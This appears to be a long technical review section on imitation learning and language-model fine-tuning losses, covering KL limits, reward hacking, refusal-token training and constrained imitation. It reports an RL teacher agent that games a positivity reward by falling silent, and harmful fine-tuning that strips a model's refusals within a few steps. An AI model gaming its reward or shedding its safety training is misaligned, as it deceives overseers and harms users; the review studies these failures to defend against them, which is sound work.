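An experiment with Mixtral, an open language model, tested part of the argument. One copy of the model played a student. The agent played a teacher and received more reward the more positive the student's replies were. The unmodified Mixtral served as the trusted policy, and the network's design kept the agent's total divergence from it below 10 or 20 over each conversation.

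With a divergence limit of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the reward model scored as neutral, at 0.5 out of 1. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences. Once a conversation has fallen silent, Mixtral itself predicts more silence, so staying silent adds almost no divergence. With a limit of 10, the teacher moved partly towards this behaviour. A limit of 10 allows a policy to do in every conversation what the trusted policy does in one out of 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student. Another language model judged the original Mixtral's teaching better than the limit-20 agent's in 89% of comparisons.

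Longer conversations lowered the average divergence per word but did not weaken the effect, so designers should track the total divergence over a run. The experiment does not confirm the whole theory. The theorem's policies are simple because they earn the most reward, which is not why silence is simple. The theorem's ideal imitator is also impossible to build, and Cohen and colleagues regard it as a warning about increasingly careful learners.

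One proposal is to replace the imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps every model of the operator that is still reasonably plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose one plausible model of the operator on a flooded street stops with probability 0.9, turns back with probability 0.1 and never speeds up, while another gives these actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Averaging the two would give speeding up a probability of 0.1. The pessimistic imitator gives the three actions 0.7, 0.1 and 0, and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.2. If the correct model is among the plausible ones, no action gets more probability than the operator would give it, so a limit on divergence from this imitator is at least as strict as a limit on divergence from the operator. Requests for help become rare over time, but when the method was proposed,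 nobody knew how to compute such an imitator for a realistic task.

### Replies and other remedies

In a LessWrong discussion with the same title as the paper, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that the plan works only until someone wants a system to do what people cannot. Another argued that reward can generalise further than behaviour, since a person can recognise a cure for malaria without being able to predict any of the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues accept part of this, and describe their proposal as a way to get decent performance without catastrophe, rather than the best possible performance. In a third reply, a commenter compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, which are small changes to an image that fool a classifier, and suggested checking whether a summary of the behaviour looks normal, as well as whether each word does.

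That suggestion addresses a weakness raised in another forum thread, *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*. A reply there argued that the penalty mostly keeps individual sentences natural and has little influence on long-term plans, so a model could write fluent paragraphs that conclude it should cheat. The argument is based on intuition, but the silent teacher example is consistent with it, since each further silence was probable under Mixtral.

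The penalty can fail even when the trusted policy is perfect. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (*Catastrophic Goodhart*, 2024) show that whether it fails depends on how often the reward is badly wrong. Suppose that, under the trusted policy, the reward overstates an outcome by more than x with probability 1/x². Errors above a million then have a probability of one in a trillion. Raising that probability to one in a thousand adds only 0.02 to the divergence, but at least 1,000 to the average measured reward. The policy's true performance does not improve, and it behaves as before 99.9% of the time. If large errors are exponentially rare instead, raising the average measured reward by 1 in the same way adds about 1 to the divergence, and the penalty works. Large errors appeared to be this rare in the reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured, but they warn that this may not hold for future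 models.

A chi-squared penalty is much harsher on rare actions:

χ² = Σ (π(a) − π₀(a))² / π₀(a)

Raising an outcome's probability from one in a trillion to one in a thousand adds 0.02 to the KL divergence but a million to the chi-squared divergence. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) supports a chi-squared penalty by proving that the divergence limits how much accuracy a reward model loses when it scores a new policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) applied the penalty to how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, so that the penalty covers the consequences of actions as well as the actions. In five environments, agents trained without a penalty always exploited the reward. Chi-squared penalties did about as well as KL penalties or better.

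*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) restates the same framework's rule for the strength of the penalty as σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the measured reward and r is its correlation with the true reward under the trusted policy. A correlation of 0.9 gives a strength of 0.44σ, and 0.5 gives 0.87σ. The designer has to estimate r, which requires some independent check on the true reward. The formula also doesn't remove Cohen and colleagues' problem, because if an imitator gives a bad action too much probability, any penalty measured from that imitator is too small.

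Correcting the reward is an alternative to restraining the policy. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained a reward model to give low estimates for unfamiliar outputs. Policies trained with an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one. The pessimistic model made the penalty unnecessary, and the penalty also excluded some good policies far from the trusted one. The 2017 margin loss was pessimistic in a similar way, since it treated actions nobody had tried as worse than the expert's.

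## Fine-tuning language models on demonstrations

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers, so it is behaviour cloning with one token as the action. The state is the prompt plus the answer so far, and the policy gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The usual loss is log loss, added up over the answer:

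loss = −Σ ln π(yₜ | prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the demonstrated token at position t. This is the log loss of a whole run, so the guarantees for discrete actions carry over if some setting of the model's weights reproduces the expert.

Suppose a demonstration reads "Never mix bleach with ammonia, even outdoors." If the model gives probability 0.5 to "Never" and 0.5 to the comma, each adds 0.69 to the loss, even though leaving out "Never" could poison someone and leaving out the comma would do no harm. As with the robot, the log loss is also the same whether the most likely alternative to "Never" is harmless ("Don't") or dangerous ("Always").

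Long answers make the important tokens count for even less. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a 325-token refusal that opens with "I cannot". Those two words make up less than 1% of the terms in the loss. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures where in an answer the choice to refuse happens, by comparing a model's token probabilities on harmful requests with those of a copy that had safety instructions. The two differed most within the first ten tokens of the answer and much less after the thirtieth.

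### Log loss and −p

Another option is to minimise −p, where p is the probability of the demonstrated token. The derivative of p with respect to the token's score is p(1 − p). The derivative of log loss with respect to p is −1/p, so its gradient with respect to the score has size (1/p) × p(1 − p) = 1 − p. For −p, the gradient has size p(1 − p).

| Probability of the demonstrated token | Push from log loss | Push from −p |
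|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

Let p be the probability the model gives to the demonstrated token. Log loss (−log p) and the loss −p have almost the same gradient when p is close to 1, but the gradient of log loss is 100 times larger when p is 1%. In a simple case with two possible tokens, and small updates made directly to their scores, −p takes about 19 times as many updates as log loss to raise p from 1% to 50%, and about 128 times as many to raise it from 0.1% to 50%.

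Minimising −p is the same as minimising the absolute loss for discrete actions, so it also favours always picking the most common choice when the demonstrations disagree.

### When each loss works better

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, compared the two losses using 8 models and 27 benchmarks in 7 domains. They expected the better loss to depend on a model's existing knowledge, which they estimated from the average probability it gave to the demonstrated tokens before fine-tuning. This knowledge was strong for mathematics, intermediate for medical questions, and weak for puzzles made of letters drawn with keyboard characters. The table shows some of their scores (%).

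| Task and model | Average probability before training | Log loss | −p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.76 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Medicine, Llama-3.1-8B | about 0.5 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 35.2 | 0 |

Training with −p gave better results than log loss for all four models in mathematics, but log loss did better for all four on the puzzles. However, three of the four models solved fewer than 2% of the puzzles with either loss, so the large gap on the puzzles comes from one model. Log loss also did better for fine-tuning in languages with little training data. For general instructions, log loss did better at 3 billion parameters, and −p did better at 14 billion.

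The advantage of −p in mathematics seems to come from ignoring unlikely tokens. A version of log loss that skipped every token with a probability below 0.2 did about as well, scoring 38.2% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When a model is already strong in the subject, many unlikely tokens only reflect the demonstrator's choice of words, and log loss mostly trains the model to copy them.

The choice of loss also depends on the length of the demonstrations. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, trained four models on mathematical reasoning of three lengths, averaging 426, 1,337 and 9,062 tokens. The −p loss did better than log loss on the short examples, but its results dropped steeply on the longest, while log loss kept improving. The long examples contain many changes of direction, marked by words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which are hard to predict, but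 the argument depends on them. Two of the models trained on the long examples with −p wrote answers averaging more than 20,000 tokens, compared with about 13,000 and 14,000 under log loss, so they may not have learned when to stop. Yu and colleagues did not tune the training settings separately for each loss, which could account for part of the gap.

Results also vary between studies. On the same medical data with Llama-3.1-8B, *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reports 47.4% with log loss and 38.6% with −p, a much wider gap than Li and colleagues found. Those models were trained for one pass through the data. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that performance on new tasks can fall early in training on long reasoning and recover later, so short runs can make a loss look worse than it is.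 A designer should therefore compare the losses on the task at hand, using the average probability as a first guide.

### Losses as target distributions

Xie and colleagues explain these differences by asking which probabilities each loss pulls the model towards. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to a token's score, and p is that token's current probability, the implied target is

Q = p − g

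With log loss, the target is always 1 for the demonstrated token and 0 for every other token. With the loss −p, where p is the probability the model gives the demonstrated token, the target for that token is 2p − p². If p is 0.9, the target is 0.99, but if p is 0.01, the target is only about 0.02. The target rises as the model learns, but at first it hardly differs from the probability the model already gives the token.

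The same account covers many other losses by writing the target as a mixture:

Q = γ × (the demonstrated token) + (1 − γ) × (some other distribution)

The weight that the training target gives to the demonstrated token is γ. Log loss sets γ to 1. The −p loss sets γ to p, the probability the model assigns to that token, and gives the remaining weight to the model's current probabilities, which teach it nothing new. A low p can mean that the demonstrator chose an unusual token or that the model has not yet learned what the demonstration shows, and the −p loss makes the update smaller in both cases.

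Xie and colleagues proposed a training target that gives the demonstrated token a weight equal to the model's probability for it, then distributes the remaining weight according to a blend of the model's and a teacher's probabilities. Suppose the model gives the demonstrated token a probability of 0.01 and the blend uses only the teacher. If the teacher gives the token 0.6, its target is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.60, but if the teacher gives it 0.001, the target is only 0.011. The teacher's probabilities can therefore help distinguish material the model has not learned from an odd word choice, as long as the teacher has learned that material.

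This method, Target-SFT, had the highest average score in all ten tested combinations of model and dataset. On one mathematics dataset, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 38.1% with Target-SFT, compared with 32.9% for −p, 30.8% for ordinary distillation from the same teacher and 16.7% for log loss. In the medical case where −p had done badly, Target-SFT beat log loss by only 0.3 points.

### Adjusting the weight by problem

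Rollout-adaptive fine-tuning sets the trust for a whole problem instead of a single token. In *RASFT* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the model first attempts a problem several times and a program checks its answers. If ζ is the share of correct attempts, the expert's answer gets the weight

W = W_min + (1 − ζ)(W_max − W_min)

Each correct attempt also becomes a training example with a fixed weight, and the program rescales all the weights to add up to 1. Suppose W_min is 0.5, W_max is 1.5 and each correct attempt has a weight of 1. If none of the eight attempts is correct, the expert's answer gets all the weight. If two are correct, it gets 38%, and if six are correct, it gets 11%.

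Miao and colleagues multiply this by p, the probability of the token, and by a factor that shrinks the update when the model already gives the answer a much higher probability than it did before training. Trained this way, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 27.7% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 13.5% for log loss and 24.2% for DFT, a method that gives essentially the same updates as −p. Without the model's own attempts, the score fell to 25.1%. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the lead over DFT shrank to 0.3 points.

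Because of the factor p, a token to which the model assigns 1% probability still gets only a hundredth of the gradient it would get from log loss, even on a problem the model always fails. The method also depends on the answer checker. If the checker tested medical advice only for the right drug, an answer that left out the warning about side effects would count as correct and reduce the weight of an expert answer that included the warning.

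### Training on the model's own answers

All these losses except rollout-adaptive fine-tuning use only text that the model did not write, which leaves them open to compounding error. On-policy distillation addresses this problem in the same way as DAgger. The model being trained, called the student, writes an answer, and a teacher model gives its next-token probabilities at every position.

Han, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Distill Where You Fail*, describe fine-tuning on the teacher's answers as minimising the forward KL divergence, KL(teacher‖student), and on-policy distillation as usually minimising the reverse, KL(student‖teacher).

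Suppose the teacher responds to a dangerous request by refusing or by suggesting something safe, and almost never complies.

| | Refuse | Suggest something safe | Comply | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.4995 | 0.4995 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Student A | 0.979 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 1.27 | 0.59 |
| Student B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.88 |

The forward divergence favours student B, even though it complies 200 times as often as the teacher, because student A almost never gives one of the teacher's two usual responses. The reverse divergence favours student A. When the training is meant to teach safety, losing some variety is usually better than complying too often. The choice of divergence matters only when the student cannot match the teacher or training stops early.

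The direction of the divergence and the source of the text can be chosen separately. Fu and colleagues trained the student on its own answers, using an equal mixture of both directions. The teacher was a frozen copy of the student with an extra instruction that encouraged it to refuse harmful prompts and help with harmless ones. This improved the balance between safety and reasoning in five models by up to 8.85 points compared with fine-tuning on fixed answers.

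Safety training often makes a model worse at reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found this effect with ordinary fine-tuning and reduced it by rewriting the safety examples to resemble the model's own text. The source of the text therefore seems to matter even when the loss function stays the same.

Safety taught this way may also last longer. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a student model using a small teacher whose original training had included safety material. They then compared the student with a model given ordinary safety training. After both were fine-tuned on school mathematics, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose by 5.0 percentage points for the student and 11.6 points for the other model. They conclude that training on the student's own answers is essential.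 But the comparison model they used to test this, which was trained on the teacher's answers, also reversed the direction of the divergence, so the test does not show which change mattered.

In *SafeSteer* (2026), the student did not learn to over-refuse, even though its teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless requests. *EOPSA* (2026) reports that once a student has begun an unsafe answer, the teacher's guidance on later tokens breaks down, because the teacher is continuing the same unsafe text. Han and colleagues found that distillation worked best on problems that the student always failed and the teacher always solved, which made up less than 4% of their data.

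### Ranking the expert's answer above the model's own

Self-play fine-tuning, which Chen, Deng and colleagues proposed in 2024, brings the margin idea to language models. In each round, a frozen copy of the model writes its own answer y′ to every prompt in the demonstrations. Training then raises the expert's answer y* relative to y′. The lead is

h = ln(π(y*)/π_old(y*)) − ln(π(y′)/π_old(y′))

where π_old is the frozen copy, and the loss is ln(1 + e^(−λh)), where λ sets how quickly the loss falls as the lead grows. This is the soft hinge for two actions, with whole answers in place of actions. At the start of a round, h is 0 and the loss is 0.69. With λ = 1, doubling the probability of the expert's answer and halving that of the model's own lowers the loss to 0.22. The frozen copy then gets the new weights and the next round begins. If the model comes to write exactly as the expert does,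 every answer is as likely to be y* as y′, and the pushes cancel on average.

Maximum Margin Planning searches for the alternative that most violates its margin, whereas self-play uses whatever answer the model generates. Self-play also has no deviation penalty, so it treats omitting a warning as no worse than omitting a comma. A designer could add one by replacing −λh in the exponent with Δ(y′) − λh, where Δ(y′) measures how bad the model's answer is. The loss would then require the expert's answer to have a larger lead over dangerous answers.

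The loss depends only on the expert answer's lead over the model's own answer, so it can fall while the expert's answer becomes less likely. For example, if the probability of the expert's answer halves and that of the model's own answer falls to a tenth of its starting value, the loss drops to 0.18. This is a reason to track the probability of the expert's answer as well as the loss.

Direct preference optimisation uses the same formula with fixed pairs of better and worse answers. When *Every Sample Counts* (2026) tested a safety version of it on Llama-2-7B, the model became more harmless but much worse at following instructions.

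### Limits on drift from an aligned model

Fine-tuning with log loss can remove safe behaviour as easily as it can add it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs. After six gradient steps, the share of harmful test requests it complied with rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. The first few tokens of its answers changed the most.

Most of the model's safety depends on those opening tokens. The safety-trained model began 96.1% of its answers to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The original model, without safety training, answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully, but only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". Log loss helps explain this pattern. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves that if a model already continues a refusal once one has begun, the later tokens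 of a refusal produce only a small gradient, so training changes the opening and leaves the rest almost unchanged.

As a result, the model has little practice at recovering. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued it harmfully 42.1% of the time. They then trained the model on 256 examples, about half of which began with part of a harmful answer and switched to a refusal. The rate fell to 2.8%. Like Pomerleau's shifted camera images, the examples that switch to a refusal show how to recover from a state that a careful expert never enters.

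Qi and colleagues also changed the loss to protect the opening tokens during later fine-tuning. Let d be ln π_aligned(yₜ) − ln π(yₜ), which is negative once fine-tuning has made the demonstrated token more likely than it was in the aligned model. The loss for that token is

(2/β) ln(1 + e^(βd))

This loss is close to log loss when β is small and to a hinge, 2 × max(0, d), when β is large. The hinge stops raising a token's probability once it reaches its value in the aligned model. The paper sets β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If fine-tuning has raised a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.1, the gradient is 2% of log loss's with β = 2 and 89% with β = 0.1.

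After fine-tuning on the 100 harmful pairs with this loss, the model complied with 4.6% of harmful requests, compared with 88.9% under log loss. It did slightly worse on ordinary tasks, with 37.4% accuracy on school mathematics, compared with 41.7% under log loss.

The protection was weaker in a later test. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,500 task examples mixed with 500 harmful ones. They compared the loss from Qi and colleagues with their own method, PACT. The table shows the percentage accuracy on each task and the percentage of harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark that succeeded.

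| Training | School mathematics: accuracy | Harmful | News topics: accuracy | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | 7.0 | 83.2 | 7.0 |
| Log loss | 81.7 | 94.5 | 89.9 | 95.0 |
| Limit on opening tokens | 56.0 | 80.0 | 89.3 | 45.5 |
| PACT | 80.9 | 29.5 | 89.1 | 13.5 |

In mathematics, the limit on opening tokens prevented the model from learning the task and did not keep it safe. The gap between the same two models was much smaller on another benchmark, StrongREJECT (10.9% and 9.3%), so its size depends on the test.

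PACT identifies 50 tokens, such as "cannot", that the aligned model uses more than its unaligned version in response to harmful requests. It adds a KL penalty to log loss that keeps the relative probabilities of those tokens close to the aligned model's. But Wang and colleagues' tests suggest that the choice of tokens was not the main reason for PACT's success. In the news task, 73% of harmful requests still succeeded with a penalty on every token, and limiting the penalty to the 50 tokens lowered this only to 69%. Giving more weight to the most important tokens lowered it to 51.5%. The largest improvement, to 10.5%, came from also computing the aligned model's probabilities with the user's prompt hidden, which reduced the influence of harmful prompts on the reference probabilities.

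Neither method is a complete defence, since the mathematics model trained with PACT still answered more than four times as many harmful requests as it did before training. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) instead varies the strength of the limit, tightening it whenever a separate model flags the current training data as risky.

### Rare safety lessons under −p

If the −p loss gives little weight to unlikely tokens, it could also give little weight to safety behaviour that the model has not yet learned, such as refusals. Searches found no published test of −p on refusals, and the main comparisons by Li and colleagues cover only mathematics, medicine, puzzles, code and general instructions.

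Some of these losses may be too weak to restore behaviour that a model has become unlikely to produce. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), harmful fine-tuning lowered five models' probability of opening with a refusal from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. If the opening were a single token, the gradient of −p raising its probability would be only 3 to 7% as large as that of log loss. The version of log loss that skips tokens with probability below 0.2 would provide no gradient for that token.

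Models are more likely to miss behaviour that appears in only some demonstrations. Suppose one answer in ten about cleaning products includes a warning, and the prompts give no clue as to which. Log loss trains the model to include the warning 10% of the time, but the −p loss is lowest when the model never includes it. More data does not change this, because the warning is still the less common choice.

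The same discount could protect a model that is already safe. An aligned model might give "Sure" a probability of 0.01 as the first token of its answer to a harmful request. A harmful demonstration that begins with "Sure" would then push the model toward that token with a strength of 0.99 under log loss and 0.0099 under −p, so −p acts like a limit on drift in this case. The protection may not extend to the rest of the answer, because later tokens can be quite likely once a harmful answer has begun.

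A direct test would fine-tune the same model with each loss on data in which 1% of the answers contain a refusal or warning, then count how often each resulting model gives one on new prompts that need it. Until someone runs that test, a designer who wants the benefits of −p can use it for ordinary examples and keep log loss for the safety examples. How much the choice of loss matters depends on the probabilities of the warning and refusal tokens before training. If they are already above 0.9, the two losses are almost the same.

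## Adding safety requirements to the training objective

An imitation loss is an average, so minimising it can produce a policy that takes one dangerous action but matches the expert more closely everywhere else. Suppose a small network has to steer the delivery robot in 1,000 recorded states and can't match the operator in all of them. One version of the network steers 2 degrees too far from the road in every state, for an average squared error of 4. Another matches the operator in 999 states and steers 30 degrees into the road in the last one, for an average of 0.9. Training on squared error favours the second version because its average is lower.

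Safer demonstrations reduce this problem but do not remove it. In *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, Cao and Borrelli (2026) trained policies to race a simulated car. Their expert, a fast planner, broke the track limits in 26% of test runs. Adding a safety filter, which replaces any action it can't certify as safe with the nearest one it can, stopped the violations. But a policy cloned from the filtered expert still broke the limits in 6.7% of runs. When a network can't fit the safe actions exactly, its errors can fall on either side of the limit.

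### A weighted penalty

The simplest remedy is to add a term for violations:

average imitation loss + λ × average violation

where λ is a weight that the designer chooses. Unlike a deviation penalty, this term applies even if the expert broke the rule too. *PILOT* (2026), for example, trains a drone planner to match an expert's planned path and adds a loss for exceeding physical limits or passing too close to obstacles.

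Distance to an obstacle is easy to measure but isn't enough to establish safety, because a car can be well inside the track and already too fast for the next bend. *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* (Cao, Joa and Borrelli, 2025) therefore defines a state as safe only if some sequence of actions leads from it to the goal without breaking a limit. The penalty is −λ ln p, where p is the estimated probability that the policy's action leads to a safe state. Estimating p requires a learned model of how the car moves and a classifier of safe states.

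The classifier's training data come from runs in which the expert and the learner share the driving. Every state in a successful run must have been safe, but a state in a failed run may have been safe too, if the mistake that caused the failure came later. The program therefore discards any state from a failed run that lies among nearby states from successful runs, and labels the rest unsafe. If "nearby" covers too wide an area, the program also discards unsafe states that sit in a sharp corner of the safe region's boundary. If it covers too small an area, the program labels some safe states unsafe.

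In a race where the policy received only camera images and its own speed, this method took no more than 80 rounds of training to produce a policy that completed 50 laps in a row. Policies trained with squared error alone never completed more than ten. The safer policy's laps were 18% slower than the expert's. Training was also unstable, and Cao and colleagues recommend stopping when performance peaks.

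The weight is hard to choose. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example in which no weight works, where the task is to minimise cos(x), for x between 0 and 90 degrees, while keeping sin(x) at or below a limit. With a limit of 0.5, the answer is 30 degrees. Minimising cos(x) + λ sin(x) gives 90 degrees for any λ below 1, which breaks the limit, and 0 degrees for any λ above 1, which is needlessly cautious. Even when a suitable weight exists, finding it takes repeated training. In another of their examples, the goal was to set half of a network's parameters to zero, and finding a weight that came within one percentage point of that target took seven full training runs.

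Their criticism applies to penalties on the whole quantity, here sin(x), and not to penalties on the excess over the limit. But penalising the squared excess has a drawback of its own. If the operator steers 10 degrees towards the road and the safe limit is 4, the policy that minimises

(a − 10)² + λ × (excess over 4)²

exceeds the limit by 6/(1 + λ) degrees. That is 0.55 degrees when λ is 10 and 0.06 when it is 100, but it is never zero. A larger weight also calls for smaller training steps, because the steps otherwise overshoot. When Cao and Borrelli shrank the steps as the theory required for a weight of 10, the car never learned to drive properly and broke the limits in 75% of runs.

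### Letting training adjust the weight

A Lagrangian turns the weight into something that training adjusts. If g is the measured violation and b is the most the designer will accept, the Lagrangian is

imitation loss + λ(g − b)

Each round moves the policy to reduce this total, then updates the weight, now called a multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(g − b))

where η is a step size. While the policy exceeds the limit, λ rises and safety counts for more. Once the policy is comfortably within the limit, λ falls and imitation takes over again. The designer states b in the units of the rule itself, such as collisions per trip, and anyone can check whether the policy meets it.

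Ramirez and colleagues tested both approaches on a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. The Lagrangian reached the target over a wide range of step sizes, but none of the fixed weights they tried did. The Lagrangian also solved the cosine example, though only with a damped update for the multiplier. They acknowledge that a limit met on training data may fail on new data. If g is an average over states, a limit of 0.01 still allows a violation of 1 in one state out of 100, which brings back the original problem.

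Sometimes no policy can satisfy every rule. If a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, the car must decelerate at 10²/(2 × 10) = 5 m/s² or more to stop in time. A comfort rule that limits deceleration to 4 m/s² then conflicts with the rule against hitting pedestrians, and the multipliers on the two rules can keep growing indefinitely. In *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning*, Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya (2026) rank the rules by importance. Each rule has a squared penalty as well as a multiplier, and the penalty on the less important rule shrinks from round to round. For convex problems, they proved that the result meets the important rule exactly, breaks the other as little as possible, and imitates the expert as closely as that allows.

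The test used a simulated car and a pedestrian who sometimes appeared at a crossing. The expert braked with random force and hit the pedestrian in 18% of runs. A policy trained with only the acceleration limit hit the pedestrian in 31% of runs because it could not brake hard enough. Treating the acceleration limit and pedestrian safety equally gave a rate of 14%, and putting pedestrian safety first gave 0%. The policy was a neural network, so the proof for the convex case does not cover these results.

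### Alternating imitation and safety steps

Cao and Borrelli keep the two aims apart. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Take one gradient step on the imitation loss.
2. Pass the policy's action in each training state through the safety filter, which returns the nearest safe action.
3. Take a gradient step that moves the policy's actions towards those safe actions.

The program repeats steps 2 and 3 K times before the next round, and K grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. With a penalty, the imitation and safety gradients oppose each other, and training ends at a compromise between the two objectives. Here the safety steps leave out the imitation loss, so it doesn't counteract their progress towards the safety limit. If each safety step halves the excess over the limit, eight steps reduce it to 1/256 of its original size.

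The guarantee assumes a fixed set of training states, a convex set of safe actions in each one, and a filter that finds the nearest safe action exactly. It also assumes that the network moves roughly as intended, which is not automatic, because correcting the action in one state changes the actions in others. Let κ be the relative error of the imitation steps and κ_S that of the safety steps, where 0 means that the actions move exactly as intended and 1 means that the error is as large as the movement. If both stay below 1 by a fixed amount and K keeps growing, the policy's actions approach the safe set in every training state. If κ + κ_S is also below 1, their final distance from the best safe actions is at most

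(κ + κ_S)/(1 − κ − κ_S) × d

where d is the distance of the demonstrations from the safe set. With errors of 0.1 and 0.2, this is 0.43d. The theorem does not cover states outside the training set.

The method did well on a simple control problem in which about 70% of the training states needed a correction. Its policies broke the limits in at most 1% of runs. Policies trained with penalty weights from 10 to 1,000 broke them in between 49% and 1% of runs and took more gradient steps to train. In a variant where only 1.5% of the states needed a correction, more than 93% of the change made by the safety steps affected states that didn't need one, and progress stalled.

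For the race, the expert supplied labels over 300 rounds of DAgger. The filter tried 57 candidate actions around the policy's own and accepted one only if the car could afterwards brake and steer back to the centre line without leaving the track. Cao and Borrelli then tested the policies without a filter, from 120 starting points for each training run.

| Training | Runs with a violation | Average lap (seconds) |
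|---|---|---|
| Cloning the expert | 15.3% | 5.144 |
| Cloning the filtered expert | 6.7% | 5.189 |
| Penalty, weight 0.1 (the best tried) | 5.8% | 5.136 |
| Penalty, weight 10 | 20.7% | 5.209 |
| Penalty, weight 10, with equal safety computation | 5.7% | 5.192 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 12.8–15.6% | 5.178–5.201 |
| Alternating steps, weight 10 | 1.0% | 5.139 |

Alternating steps cut violations from 15% to 1%, about a sixth of the rate with the best penalty weight, without slowing the car. The method still needs a large enough weight on the safety steps. At weights of 1 or less, it led to violations in 12.7% of runs, against 9.1% for the penalty. Keeping the safe actions fixed within a round, instead of recomputing them before every safety step, raised violations from 1.0% to 6.1%.

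The theory does not explain the result, because the theorem's conditions did not hold. The filter corrected only 6 to 7.5% of the states it checked, and around nine-tenths of the change made by the safety steps affected states that needed no change. Cao and Borrelli traced the gain to the data. When they trained an ordinary clone from scratch on the states and labels collected during a run with alternating steps, it broke the limits in 3.6% of runs, compared with 31% for a clone trained on data from an ordinary run. The safety steps had changed where the car drove while DAgger was collecting labels, and training on those states produced safer driving. Cao and Borrelli did not repeat this test with data from the penalty runs. The benefit would disappear with a fixed log of demonstrations, because the policy can't influence which states the log contains.

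### A margin against forbidden actions

Many machines already reject certain commands. A robot vacuum cleaner turns round at an obstacle, and a motor controller rejects a movement that would overheat the motor. These rejections label forbidden actions with no extra work, but ordinary Q-learning uses the labels poorly. If the machine rejects an action, the state stays the same and the reward is zero, so the target for that action is γ times the value of the best action in the same state. With γ = 0.99, the target for a forbidden action is 99% of the best action's value.

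Seurin, Preux and Pietquin (2019), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, turned the expert margin on Q-values upside down. Instead of holding one action above all the others, their loss holds each forbidden action a⁻ below every valid one:

max(0, Q(s, a⁻) + m − min over valid a of Q(s, a))

If the valid actions have Q-values of 0.6 and 0.4, the forbidden one has 0.45 and the margin m is 0.1, the loss is 0.15. The paper's pseudocode reverses the sign of the margin, which would delay the correction until the forbidden action's Q-value exceeded a valid action's by m. Computing the loss requires knowing which actions are valid in each state, so a second network learns to predict this from past refusals.

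They added this loss, with a weight of 0.5, to Q-learning agents that had no demonstrations. In a maze with 15 actions, only three worked in each room, and the room's colour showed which. Ordinary Q-learning found the exit 20% of the time. With the margin loss, the agent attempted far fewer forbidden actions and learned a near-optimal route. In a text game with 46 possible commands, ordinary Q-learning succeeded about half the time. The margin loss again reduced the number of rejected commands and sped up learning.

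The same term could be used with an expert margin in a method such as DQfD, since both act on Q-values, but it would distort them much as the margin does. A rejected action wastes one step and a valid wrong turn may waste two, yet the loss always ranks the rejected action lower. This makes sense if a rejection signals danger, but less so if it only means that a door is locked. The method needs a list of discrete actions, and it learns nothing about the danger of an action unless the machine rejects it.

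### Learning a cost from undesirable runs

Sometimes nobody can write the rule down, but people can recognise a bad run when they see one. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, start from a large log of runs that complete the task with varying degrees of safety, plus a small set marked as undesirable. A network gives each state-action pair a cost between 0 and 1. Training raises the probability

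e^(C_bad) / (e^(C_bad) + e^(C_log))

where C_bad is the total cost of a stretch of an undesirable run and C_log is the total for a stretch from the log. This is log loss with two options, so it pushes the undesirable total above the other. A further loss gives neighbouring moments in a run similar internal representations.

A second network then estimates Q_c, the total future cost of an action. The aim is to minimise log loss on the recorded actions while keeping the expected total cost at or below a limit b. The relaxed loss that Burnwal and colleagues train on is

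log loss + α × Q_c(first state, policy's action)

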